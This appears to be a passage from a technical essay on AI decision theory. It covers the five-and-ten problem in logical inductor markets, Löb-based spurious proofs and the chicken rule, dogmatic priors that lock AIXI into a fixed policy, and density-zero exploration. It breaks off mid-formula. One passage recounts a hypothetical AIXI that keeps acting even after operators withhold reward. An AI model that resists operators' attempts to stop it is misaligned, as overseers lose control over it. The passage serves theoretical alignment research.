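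When payoffs are random, a false pessimistic belief can survive even if pessimists don't start with most of the money. In the earlier choice between options A and B, with ties again going to B, suppose one trader correctly thinks B succeeds 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and each has $500. On every round, each trader divides its whole wealth between contracts on B succeeding and contracts on B failing, in proportion to its beliefs. The market's estimate for B is then the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. It starts at 0.5, level with A, so the agent tries B. If B fails, the accurate trader drops to $200, the pessimist rises to $800, and the estimate falls to 0.32. The agent switches to A and all further bets on B are void, so the pessimist keeps its $800. The agent abandons B as soon as failures outnumber successes, which happens one time in four, as with the Beta(1,1)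 prior.

The extreme construction is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would fail, but it shows correctly how they fail. Whenever the balance of wealth makes the best action look worse than another, the agent stops taking the best action, so the balance can no longer change. Bayesian planners can get stuck in a similar way if their prior predicts disaster after any change of policy.

William_S also suggested that, before each decision, the designer bring in traders with enough money to keep the probability of every action above some small ε, in the hope that the pessimist would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat objected that the pessimist's contracts are void unless the agent actually takes the 10, so it isn't enough for the market to give the 10 some probability. The payoff table shows that a trader gains exactly 0 on such a contract when the agent does not take A, whatever probability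 the market gave A. The new traders would lose money instead, because if they held the price of "Aₙ = 10" at 10 cents, they would pay 10 cents a share every round for shares that never pay out. The pessimist starts to lose only if the agent sometimes takes the 10, which ε-exploration is meant to ensure.

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

A similar failure can occur in agents that rely only on proofs, without probabilities. Garrabrant regards the two failures as the same problem in different settings.

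An agent that knows its own source code faces the five-and-ten problem once. It looks for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the 5, my utility is x, and if I take the 10, my utility is y", where x is greater than y. It takes the 5 if it finds one, and takes the 10 if it has found none after a long search.

Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, my utility is 0.5, and if I take the 10, my utility is 0". If the agent can find a proof of S, it takes the 5, even though the 10 is better. It then gets 0.5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if S has a proof that the agent can find, S is true.

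A formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. This result in logic is called Löb's theorem. The agent's proof system can prove that conditional using the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can also prove S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds this proof and takes the 5. Researchers call the second half of S, "if I take the 10, my utility is 0", a spurious counterfactual. The proof is valid, and the statement is true in the logical sense, but only because the agent doesn't take the 10.

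In both settings, the agent avoids the 10 because it has a low opinion of it, so nothing ever contradicts that opinion. In the market, the opinion arises only if wealth starts out unluckily distributed, whereas Löb's theorem and a long enough search are sufficient to produce it in the proof-based agent.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Before comparing any utilities, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Suppose again that S has a proof. The agent can also prove from the definition of its utility that taking the 10 yields 1. Since its utility can't be both 0 and 1, it can then prove that it will not take the 10. The chicken rule then makes it take the 10, so S is false. The argument that S is true if it has a proof therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer gives a proof of S.

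The chicken rule makes the agent take the 10 if it proves that it won't. Such a proof would make its own conclusion false, so if the proof system proves only true statements, the agent never has to act on the rule. This is a large advantage over ε-exploration, Garrabrant's counterpart for markets, in which the agent must repeatedly take actions that look bad.

The commenter cousin_it noted that even the chicken rule is unnecessary in some idealised settings, such as when the agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. He concluded that the wealthy trader seems to be a problem with the approximation, not the ideal. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability can deal with the five-and-ten problem, but he thought that learning by induction was a different kind of problem and would require new ideas. His caution seems right,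 because the agent in front of the closed machine needs more facts, and an oracle only helps it work out what follows from the facts it already has.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is a correct answer for such agents to find. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* presents logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a program gave a different output, as a promising path. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the question of what would follow from an output a program does not give is not well posed. Repeating the problem avoids part of this dispute, because one can make the agent take the 10 on a later round and see what it gets.

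### Whether the agent simply prefers the 5

On another reading of the wealthy-trader example, the agent makes no mistake. It would take the 5 on every round forever, and nothing would ever surprise it. An observer who knew only its behaviour would conclude that it likes fives. On this view, an agent's preferences are whatever best predicts its actions, so the utility function Aₙ/10 is a bad description of this agent. The order of the traders gives an agent something like a character, and anyone who wants an agent that prefers tens can reorder them.

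For some agents, "preference" is a reasonable name for the bias that decides whether they take the 5 or the 10. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* describes agents that have no separate utility function, and whose actions are predictions about themselves that come true because they believe them. If such an agent confidently predicts that it will take the 5, it takes the 5, and the prediction is correct. Predicting the 10 would also have been correct. With no utility function that ranks the 10 above the 5, it is hard to say what the agent's mistake would be.

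Garrabrant's agent compares expected utilities and takes the 5 only when its expected utility is higher. The wealthy trader bets on how much utility the 10 would bring, and loses money as soon as the agent takes it. In the small market, ten observations of the 10 were enough to make the agent choose it from then on. An agent that simply liked fives would have no reason to switch after learning that tens are worth more, and it would keep taking the 5 even if the 5 became worthless. Garrabrant's agent would switch to the 10 once the market's expected utility for the 5 fell below that for the 10.

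The agent's only errors are about what the 10 would bring, and a trader can't profit from them while the agent keeps taking the 5, so the market can't correct this bias. Many other biases may eventually give way because they cause wrong predictions, which enrich a trader that favours the other option. A defender of the preference reading could argue that a mistake would show up here in the same way. But the market looks the same whether the agent prefers the 5 or is wrong about the 10, so the absence of internal conflict is no evidence of a preference. To tell the two apart, one has to look at how the agent's program uses its beliefs, or get the agent to take the 10 and see whether it changes its mind.

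## Bayesian planners that expect disaster from any change of policy

The agents in the earlier examples either ignored the value of information or gave up on an option after a few bad results. An agent that plans perfectly and rules nothing out can also fail to recover if it expects disaster from any change of policy.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, is the standard test of this hope. It gives a positive prior weight to every computable environment, meaning every program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how the prior favours simple environments, with each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halving its weight. To choose an action, AIXI compares the expected discounted reward of every plan, including plans that first gather information and then use it. No computer can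 do this calculation exactly, but AIXI shows what perfect planning could achieve.

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI on a poor policy forever, even though the prior gives the true environment positive weight.

### The dogmatic prior

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the discounted average of the rewards the agent expects from it, so the value also lies between 0 and 1.

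Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy π, however bad, and any ε > 0, there is a prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε. This prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. They call it dogmatic because the agent conforms to π as if to an ideology, expecting that deviating would bring zero reward forever.

Leike's thesis gives the version of the proof that is easiest to follow. It pairs each environment with a punishing copy, which behaves exactly like the original while the agent follows π but gives a reward of 0 forever from the agent's first deviation onwards. A program can check whether the agent is following π, so the copies are computable and AIXI's list of environments already includes them. Only the weights need to change. Suppose the copies outweigh the originals by 19 to 1, and the agent expects a return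 of 0.1 from following π.

| Hypotheses | Share of the weight | Value of following π | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5% | 0.1 | at most 1 |
| Punishing copies | 95% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 | at most 0.05 |

The agent therefore follows π. Until it deviates, an original and its copy give every result the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 19 to 1 even after a million rounds.

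Making the agent more patient doesn't help. In the two-lever problem, a trial sacrificed at most one round's reward, so a long enough future made it worthwhile. Here the agent expects deviating to lose it the reward from every later round. A longer future raises the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion, so the agent values deviating at no more than 0.05, whatever the discount rate. In the five-and-ten problem, an AIXI with this prior will never try the 10 once it has learned to expect 0.5 a round from always taking the 5.

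### When the agent does deviate

The agent deviates from π only when it expects little reward from following it. Suppose the best alternative to π is worth 0.6 under the originals. Deviating is then worth 5% of that, or 0.03, so the agent stays with π at least until it expects less than 0.03 from π.

Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns the true value of the policy it follows, so it can find out that π is this bad. If π really pays 0.01 forever, the agent's estimate falls to about 0.01, and giving up π becomes worthwhile if the alternatives are worth more than 0.2 in the originals. Any reward above zero after the deviation then refutes all the punishing copies at once, because they all predict zero reward. A dogmatic prior can therefore keep the agent on a mediocre policy forever, but the agent may eventually abandon a terrible one.

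How bad π must be before the agent abandons it depends on ε. In the discussion of *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum post about the theorem, one commenter imagined an AIXI whose policy is to print "I am stupid" forever. An operator could try to stop it by withholding all reward. But the commenter pointed out that if ε is small enough, even stray rewards caused by cosmic rays might keep the agent printing.

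Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to several familiar tasks. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a nonzero expected reward. In a world with many states, it can get stuck repeating any loop that gives some reward. In sequence prediction, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, so it averages 1/3 per round, while random guessing would average 1/2.

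AIXI succeeds at the prediction task if it maximizes only the current round's reward. On rounds where π gives the wrong bit, it learns to expect no reward from following π, so it loses nothing by trying the other bit. A forward-looking agent follows π even on those rounds, because it won't risk losing the reward from later rounds on which π is right. Looking ahead protected agents from early bad luck in the bandit examples, but here it allows the threat of disaster to keep the agent following π.

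### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent indifferent between its actions if it has two actions and cares only about its first m rounds. Every environment program begins with a string of m bits, one for each round, and a 1 means that the environment swaps the two actions on that round. All m-bit strings have equal weight.

If the agent chooses "left" on round 5, the environment is equally likely to receive "left" or "right". The swaps are independent, so what the agent saw on rounds 1 to 4 doesn't help. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's choices depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

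This prior is more fragile than the dogmatic one. It requires every program to be longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the prior stays the same. A forecaster with such a prior has a similar problem, since the usual limit on her mistakes would exceed m and so would not restrict how many she makes in the first m rounds.

### Failures under every prior

Choosing a better prior can't solve the whole problem. Orseau (2010) had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that no fixed prior makes AIXI asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. This is true even under a weaker standard, which requires only that the average gap between the agent's value and the best attainable value shrink to zero.

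The key step in Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives 0, and AIXI never pulls the right lever after round 1,000. A second environment is identical up to round 1,000, but from then on its right lever gives 1. AIXI gets the same results in both environments, so it acts the same way in both and never discovers the change. A prior with more weight on the second environment might make AIXI try the right lever once more on round 1,001, but once it stops for good, it would miss a later change in the same way.

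Leike and Hutter start with a policy and construct a prior that keeps a Bayesian agent following it. Orseau's result takes the prior as given and constructs an environment in which an agent with that prior fails.

Leike and Hutter mention an important exception for environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent considers only such environments, each with a simple state that it can observe, and looks further and further ahead as time goes on, its value converges to the best attainable. It recovers because its prior excludes every environment that punishes a mistake forever, which leaves no punishing copies to give weight to. AIXI's prior rules nothing out, so it is certain to include the true environment, but it also includes every punishing copy.

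### Why "optimal" proved too weak a word

Before these results, part of the case for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy, including "always take the 5", has this property if the environments include all the computable ones. Any rival to a policy π chooses differently from π after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes π's choice and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it can't do at least as well everywhere.

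A measure of intelligence named after Shane Legg and Hutter averages a policy's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* still presents AIXI as the upper bound on this measure, but AIXI is sure to get the top score only if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another universal prior. Under some universal priors, a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

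### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study embedded agents, whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its beliefs about itself and the rest of the world can then be linked, so that learning about its own actions changes what it expects others to do.

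This matters when agents resemble each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that thinks it is playing against a copy of itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Under evidential choice, it should then cooperate.

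In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play this game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that a policy defects forever if its opponent does. If α is greater than m/(1 + m), the agents may defect at first but eventually cooperate forever. If α is lower, they never stop defecting.

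With m = 0.25, the boundary is at α = 0.2. Suppose two agents that really are copies start at α = 0.1. As each sees the other match its every move, its confidence that they are copies rises from 10%, but only to about 31%. More defection can't raise it further, because two unrelated players who both happened to defect forever would make exactly the same moves.

Meulemans and colleagues describe such outcomes as subjective embedded equilibria. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what it sees, but its beliefs about actions it doesn't take can be false. If the agent is certain of its own choice, its conditional expectations for the other actions are undefined. The definition therefore uses the limit of its expectations as the probabilities of those actions shrink to zero. As with the market's ratio of two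 tiny prices, this limit can take almost any value.

When agents must learn about their rewards from experience, the definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium excludes hardly anything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any true environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies such an equilibrium. For example, each agent may believe that any deviation would be catastrophic. The result also holds for agents that, like AIXI, leave themselves out of their model.

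An agent that predicts its own actions can still hold dogmatic beliefs, and self-prediction can make them arise in another way. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can expect that deviating from its policy would cause a disaster. An embedded agent can instead treat its own deviation as evidence that it lives in a disastrous universe. For example, an agent that expects to go right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it would treat going right as evidence of the damage.

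In simple repeated games, players know the payoffs and see each other's moves. If their beliefs aren't coupled, any behaviour in a subjective equilibrium could also occur in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Coupled beliefs can produce additional subjective equilibria that don't correspond to any equilibrium based on the real connections between the agents.

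### Whether paranoid hypotheses are too complex to matter

A punishing copy seems contrived as a hypothesis, because its program has to contain the original environment, a description of π and a rule for punishing deviations. If the additions take 20 bits, a simplicity prior gives the copy about a millionth of the original's weight, and the possibility of punishment hardly affects the value of deviating. A commenter on the forum post suspected that the problem would arise only in a programming language designed to create it. The reply was that this seemed right but was not a proof.

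Simplicity depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. Any universal machine can imitate any other by putting a translator in front of the program, so changing machines changes program lengths by at most a constant. A forecaster can tolerate this, but for AIXI even a small constant can greatly change its behaviour. One can design a machine that favours punishing environments by default and behaves like an ordinary machine only when a program starts with a special prefix. Leike and Hutter calculate that the prefix needs at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is five bits for ε = 0.05.

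In the other direction, an ordinary machine needs a much longer translator to imitate the dogmatic one, because the translator must describe π. This supports the objection when π is complex. But policies such as "always take the 5" and "do nothing" have very short descriptions, so dogmas about them are not complex.

Hutter had suggested accepting only machines that have a short translator on some reference machine, and one could also require a short translator in the other direction. Leike and Hutter reply that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. They also note that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily machines can simulate one another, but failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. They still consider their own dogmatic and indifferent machines unnatural.

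The objection is persuasive against the extreme case. Someone who picked an ordinary programming language would be very unlucky to get odds of 19 to 1 that an arbitrary policy will be punished. But picking an ordinary language would not guarantee recovery, because Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior. A hypothesis that predicts disaster can also be simple. "One wrong move is fatal" is short and sometimes true, so an agent that gave it no weight would probably get itself killed.

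Commenters on the post disagreed about the remedy. One proposed an early learning phase in which operators override the agent's choices and make it try many different actions, until the evidence outweighs a bad prior. Another objected that no such phase could test everything. The agent might give a large weight to a universe just like ours except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up, and safe training could never refute this. This commenter argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, so the task is to define such a prior. The commenters did not settle on a definition.

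Other researchers add exploration to the agent. Meulemans and colleagues note that the value of information often doesn't motivate enough exploration to overcome dogmatic beliefs, and point to more active methods such as Thompson sampling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a simpler way to add exploration to Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that takes the action it predicts will have the highest value. The paper argues that the original attempt to prove Self-AIXI asymptotically optimal relied on unjustified assumptions. Meulemans and colleagues show that one condition they adapted from the original Self-AIXI work fails for universal priors.

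The proposed fix is to make Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability on each round. Its value then ends up within some margin of the best attainable, and the margin depends on how often it explores. Such a rule would eventually make a dogmatic agent deviate from π, and the first reward above zero would end its expectation of punishment. If the punishment were real, the agent would lose all its future reward by deviating.

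## How much exploration the market needs

A pessimist can keep the 10 looking worthless because its contracts are void whenever the agent takes the 5. ε-exploration removes this protection by making the agent take each action with at least a small probability ε on every round, however bad the action looks, so the pessimist occasionally has to pay out.

How large ε must be depends on how much harm exploration can do. We assume for now that each action affects only its own round, so exploring does no lasting harm, and that nothing in the environment predicts the exploration or reacts to it.

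### A fixed rate

Suppose the agent takes the 10 with probability 0.01 on each round, even when the 5 looks better. It can then expect to have tried the 10 ten times by round 1,000. In the small market described earlier, ten trials were enough to make the 10 look better than the 5.

A pessimist also can't hold the price down forever by staking less on each round. With finite wealth and unlimited trials, it must either go broke or keep cutting its stakes. If it cuts them enough to survive, its bets become too small to hold the price down.

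But the exploration never stops. Once the agent prefers the 10, the same rule makes it take the 5 on 1% of rounds. It loses 0.5 each time, or 0.005 per round on average. By the definition used here, this agent does not recover, because the share of rounds on which it takes the worse action never shrinks to zero.

A smaller ε reduces the permanent loss from exploration but lengthens the period of error. With ε = 0.0001, the agent needs about 100,000 rounds to get its ten trials and loses about 50,000 units of utility while it waits, compared with about 500 units at ε = 0.01. The larger rate yields more total utility for about the first ten million rounds.

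### Rates that shrink

One remedy is to explore less over time. As the probability of exploring falls to zero, so does the expected loss from exploring in each round. But if the probability falls too fast, agents may not explore enough to correct poor early beliefs.

Suppose the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on round n, so 1/2 on the first round, 1/4 on the second, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so on average the agent tries the 10 only once over all rounds. The false belief can survive forever, because there is a 29% chance that the agent never tries the 10, and the chance that it makes the ten trials needed in the small market is less than one in 10¹⁶.

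If the agent explores with probability 1/n on round n, the expected total number of trials is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. However, the expected number doesn't reach ten until round 12,367. After that the agent loses almost nothing by exploring, with fewer than seven more trials expected by round ten million. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent overtakes the one with a fixed exploration rate of 0.01 after about 1.1 million rounds.

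An exploration rate proportional to 1/n also works in an ordinary bandit. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) note that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds when the exploration rate is fixed, and they prove that it grows only logarithmically with a 1/n rate. Their agent explores with probability cK/(d²n), where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. For two arms that succeed 50% and 80% of the time, with c = 6 and d = 0.3, this probability is about 133/n, so the agent explores on every one of the first 133 rounds.

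The factor has to be this large because payoffs are random, so a single trial is weak evidence. The agent needs enough trials for its chance of misjudging the arms to fall as fast as its exploration rate. The agent must also know something about the gap in advance. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Auer and colleagues found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all seven test problems.

### Traders that bet on selected rounds

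In that bandit, each arm's average payoff is the same on every round, so trying an arm on one round gives evidence about its payoff on all the others. A trader in a market can treat rounds differently, for example by pricing the 10 correctly on most rounds but as worthless on rounds of a particular kind.

Suppose a wealthy pessimist bets against the 10 only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Under the 1/n schedule, the agent explores on these rounds with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which is the schedule that failed before. On average, the agent will explore on only one of these rounds, however long it runs. Other traders can't win the pessimist's money on the remaining rounds, even if they predict them perfectly, because the pessimist doesn't bet on them.

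This agent may still meet the strict definition of recovery, like Leike's agent that pulls the bad lever only on powers of two. The same applies if its mistakes fall on any other set of rounds over which the 1/n schedule has a finite total. But the definition counts all rounds equally, and the neglected rounds might be the ones that matter most. For example, an agent that makes small purchases on ordinary rounds and signs a major contract on every power of two could meet the definition by doing well on the purchases, even if it handled every contract badly.

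Exploring more often catches this pessimist but leaves room for one that bets on fewer rounds.

| Probability of exploring on round n | Expected explorations in the first million rounds | Rounds on which a pessimist can still survive | Expected explorations on those rounds, ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 14 | 1, 4, 9, 16, … (squares) | 1.6 |
| 1/√n | 2,000 | 2, 4, 8, 16, … (powers of two) | 2.4 |
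| 1/log₂ n, from round 2 | 54,500 | 4, 16, 256, 65,536, … (each the square of the last) | 1 |

Any exploration rate that falls to zero has this weakness if a trader can compute it quickly. The trader waits for a round when the rate is below 1/2, then for one when it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and bets against the 10 only on those rounds. The agent, on average, explores at most once across all of those rounds, however slowly the rate falls.

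### A separate schedule for every set of rounds

Scott Garrabrant's solution, density-zero exploration, uses a separate exploration schedule for each set of rounds that a trader could pick out. Traders have to run efficiently, so only efficiently computable sets matter. A set is efficiently computable if a program can decide whether round n belongs to it, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

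The designer assigns a positive weight p(X) to each such set X, with the weights adding up to 1. One way is to spread the weight over all programs that provably run fast enough. The probability that the agent explores on round n is the sum of the contributions from every set. A set X contributes p(X)/k if round n is its k-th member, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the set of all rounds has weight 1/2, the set of even rounds has weight 1/4, and the set of powers of two, starting from 2, has weight 1/8. All other sets share the remaining 1/8 and are left out of the table.

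| Set | Weight | Contribution on round 1,023 | Contribution on round 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 1/2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Even rounds | 1/4 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Powers of two | 1/8 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| Total | | 0.0005 | 0.0135 |

Round 1,024 is only the tenth power of two, so the set of powers of two still adds a lot to the chance of exploring. The agent is about 28 times as likely to explore on round 1,024 as on round 1,023, and the pessimist that bets only on rounds that are powers of two is no longer safe.

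The method has to explore infinitely often on every efficiently computable infinite set X of rounds, and its exploration rate has to fall to zero. It meets the first requirement because the agent explores on the k-th round in X with probability at least p(X)/k, and the sum p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) is infinite for any positive p(X). Since the agent makes a separate random draw on each round, it will explore infinitely often on X with probability one. A trader that makes the same bet against a good action on every round in X will therefore run out of money.

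The rate eventually falls below any positive target, such as 0.01. A finite list of sets holds all but 0.005 of the total weight, and the remaining sets together never contribute more than 0.005. The contribution of each set on the list shrinks toward zero as k grows, so after enough rounds the whole list contributes less than 0.005 and the total stays below 0.01. The same argument works for any other positive target, so the share of rounds on which the agent explores falls to zero, hence the name "density-zero".

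The method avoids the earlier objection because no efficient program can compute its exploration rate. If one could, a trader could use it to pick out a set of rounds along which the rate falls rapidly. That set would be efficiently computable but contain only a finite amount of exploration, which the first property rules out. Computing the exploration rate therefore takes the agent more computing time than any trader has.

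### How long recovery can take

The guarantee holds only in the limit. Suppose X has a weight of 0.01 and only the exploration X itself contributes is counted. The expected number of explorations on the first K members of X is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). For this to reach 1, the sum in brackets must reach 100, which takes about 10⁴³ members of X. Even then, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never explored on X.

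The ten trials that overturned the price in the small market would take about 10⁴³⁴ members of X. If X is the set of powers of two, even the 10⁴³rd member is a round whose number has about 3 × 10⁴² digits. At one round per second, about 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds would have passed since the Big Bang.

Most sets must also have a weight below 0.01, because the designer has to divide a total weight of 1 among infinitely many of them. The wait grows exponentially with 1/p(X). Other sets that overlap with X can shorten it, and a designer who knows which rounds matter can give them more weight. For a pessimist that bets on every round, giving the set of all rounds a weight of 1/2 is enough to produce ten expected trials within about 270 million rounds.

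An agent that is guaranteed to recover eventually may still hold a false belief for longer than anyone could run the agent. The weights p are a kind of prior over where mistakes might be, and a poor choice of weights delays recovery much as a poor distribution of wealth does.

Rare actions are also harder to evaluate. *Musings on Exploration*, an essay that criticises exploration rules, points out that estimates conditional on an unlikely event are less reliable than those conditional on a likely one. The expected utility of the 10 depends on the ratio of two prices. Both prices shrink as exploration becomes rarer, so they have to be more precise for the agent to choose well.

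A commenter on the essay suggested that an agent need not do most of this exploring itself. In the theory of logical inductors, each round can stand for a different agent, with later agents larger than earlier ones. A very large agent could simulate a smaller one facing the five-and-ten problem and learn from what happened when it explored. The essay's author replied that the sequence would still explore infinitely often. Simulation changes which agents suffer the losses from exploring and makes single decisions easier to learn about, but running 10⁴³ simulations is also infeasible.

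### Exploration triggered by a price

The schedules so far rely on random draws. The agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* is a deterministic program, and it explores when the market becomes too confident about what it will do. Before comparing expected utilities, it checks two prices:

Take the 5 if P(Aₙ = 5) < ε. Take the 10 if P(Aₙ = 10) < ε.

Suppose the 10 looks worse than the 5, so the agent takes the 10 only when this clause fires. If the price of "Aₙ = 10" stayed below ε, the clause would fire every time, and a trader could buy shares for less than ε that always paid $1. If the price stayed above ε, the clause would never fire, and a trader could sell worthless shares for more than ε on every round. Either pattern would allow unlimited profits, so the price has to stay close to ε. The agent therefore takes the 10 on about a fraction ε of rounds, and no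 trader can reliably predict which ones. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes two ways for an agent to randomise, using self-referring sentences like this one or using a random number generator in its environment.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between the market's average price and the actual frequency of an event repeatedly returns close to zero, but in general it can grow large in between. The agent might therefore explore many times in a row and then not at all for a very long time. For the agent with a fixed ε, Garrabrant accordingly claims only that the share of rounds on which it takes the 5 keeps returning to about ε or less.

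A fixed threshold has the same permanent cost as a fixed probability of exploring. But letting the threshold fall as 1/n is riskier than letting a probability fall, because traders can influence whether the clause fires. Garrabrant gives an example with three traders, which act together only on a very sparse set of rounds. In terms of the five-and-ten problem:

- A trader with almost all the money holds the expected utility of the 10 at 0.
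- Another holds the price of "Aₙ = 10" slightly above the threshold of 1/n, so the clause doesn't fire.
- A third holds the expected utility of the 5 very slightly above 0, so the 5 looks better.

The agent takes the 5 on all of these rounds. The rich trader loses nothing, as before. The trader that blocks the clause loses money on shares that never pay out, but the shares are very cheap. If it buys 1,000 shares on each round that is a power of two, it spends about $500 on round 2, $250 on round 4 and $125 on round 8, and its total losses never go much above $1,000. Garrabrant's example uses a much sparser set of rounds, which costs even less. The third trader's losses are limited too.

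Under random exploration at the same rate, the pessimist that bets on rounds numbered by powers of two needs some luck, because the agent has a 71% chance of exploring on at least one of those rounds. With the clause, the agent never explores on the chosen rounds. If the threshold stayed at a fixed ε, a trader would pay at least ε per share each time it blocked exploration, and would eventually run out of money.

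The density-zero method can also supply the thresholds. Blocking the clause on the k-th member of X then costs at least p(X)/k per share, and these costs add up to infinity. So no trader can afford to block it on every round in X, as long as other traders can take the opposite side of its bets.

### When results arrive late

Whether they can take that side depends on how soon the agent's action is revealed to the market. An alignment researcher who tried to prove that the clause fires infinitely often on X began by supposing it doesn't. A trader could then sell shares in "the agent explores" on every round in X. Ignoring the factor p(X), it would collect at least $1 on the first round, 50 cents on the second, 33 cents on the third and so on, and the total would grow without limit. After some point it would never have to pay out. No trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk against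 a logical inductor, so the clause would have to fire infinitely often.

The argument fails if results come in slowly. Until a result is known, each share the trader has sold might still cost it $1. After 1,000 sales at these prices, it would have collected about $7.49 and might owe $1,000. The definition of a logical inductor measures a trader's losses by the worst outcome that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, so this trader's risk has no limit.

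A trader that waits for each bet to settle before making the next may earn only a limited amount. Suppose the result for the k-th member of X is known only when the 2k-th member arrives. The trader could then sell on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th members and so on, and its total income would never exceed $2. Such waits don't undermine most proofs about logical inductors, because the trader in those proofs makes at least some fixed profit each time, and infinitely many such profits add up to infinity however far apart they are. The waits matter here because the profits shrink while the trader waits.

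The researcher still expected the clause to fire infinitely often, and later withdrew the objection, calling it correct but not very relevant. The proof needs only one more assumption, that X contains an infinite, sparser set of rounds B on which results arrive in time. If f(n) is the n-th round in B, a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), and the result of round f(n) must reach the market by roughly round f(n + 1). Garrabrant and colleagues use the same condition, which they call good feedback, to prove that a market's prices have no lasting bias.

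This assumption is enough because B is an efficiently computable set, so the density-zero method gives B its own weight and schedule. In the example above, B could be the members of X at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Under the schedule for X, the prices on these rounds fall as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Under B's own schedule, they fall only as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, multiplied by p(B). A trader that sells only on B can therefore wait for each result and still collect an unlimited amount if the clause stops firing. So the clause must fire infinitely often on B, and therefore also on X.

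The assumption is mild: it holds whenever some computable function limits how long results take, because one can then choose rounds far enough apart. But slower results require a sparser B, which makes the wait for recovery even longer. Random exploration partly avoids this problem, because the draws happen whether or not anyone can bet on them, and slow results only postpone the pessimist's losses.

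*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* makes the stronger assumption that the market learns the true utility promptly after every round, and it uses no exploration steps. Its agent has a finite list of models of how its choices lead to utility. It sets aside any model whose predictions don't match the utility it gets, then acts on the remaining model that predicts the highest utility. If that model's prediction is too high, the agent gets less than predicted, which is evidence against the model.

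This optimism works only when the list of models is finite. Suppose pressing a button always gives the agent an electric shock, and for every number n there is a model in which the shocks stop after n presses and each later press brings a reward. However many shocks the agent has had, some remaining model predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent keeps pressing.

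## When the environment predicts or punishes exploration

Exploration can correct a false belief about the 10 because ten dollars are worth the same whether the agent takes them by choice or at random. More generally, every exploration schedule described so far assumes that an action has the same result when the agent takes it at random as when the agent chooses it. Doctors make the same assumption when they prescribe a drug based on a trial that assigned it by coin toss.

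*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent with an exploration rule can take any action either because it has the highest expected utility or because the rule triggered it. The two cases may need different amounts of computing time, and one may be easier to predict than the other. If the environment responds to either difference, exploring teaches the agent only what happens when it takes an action to explore.

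### A predictor with the same beliefs as the agent

Garrabrant changes the utility function in the five-and-ten problem to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000,

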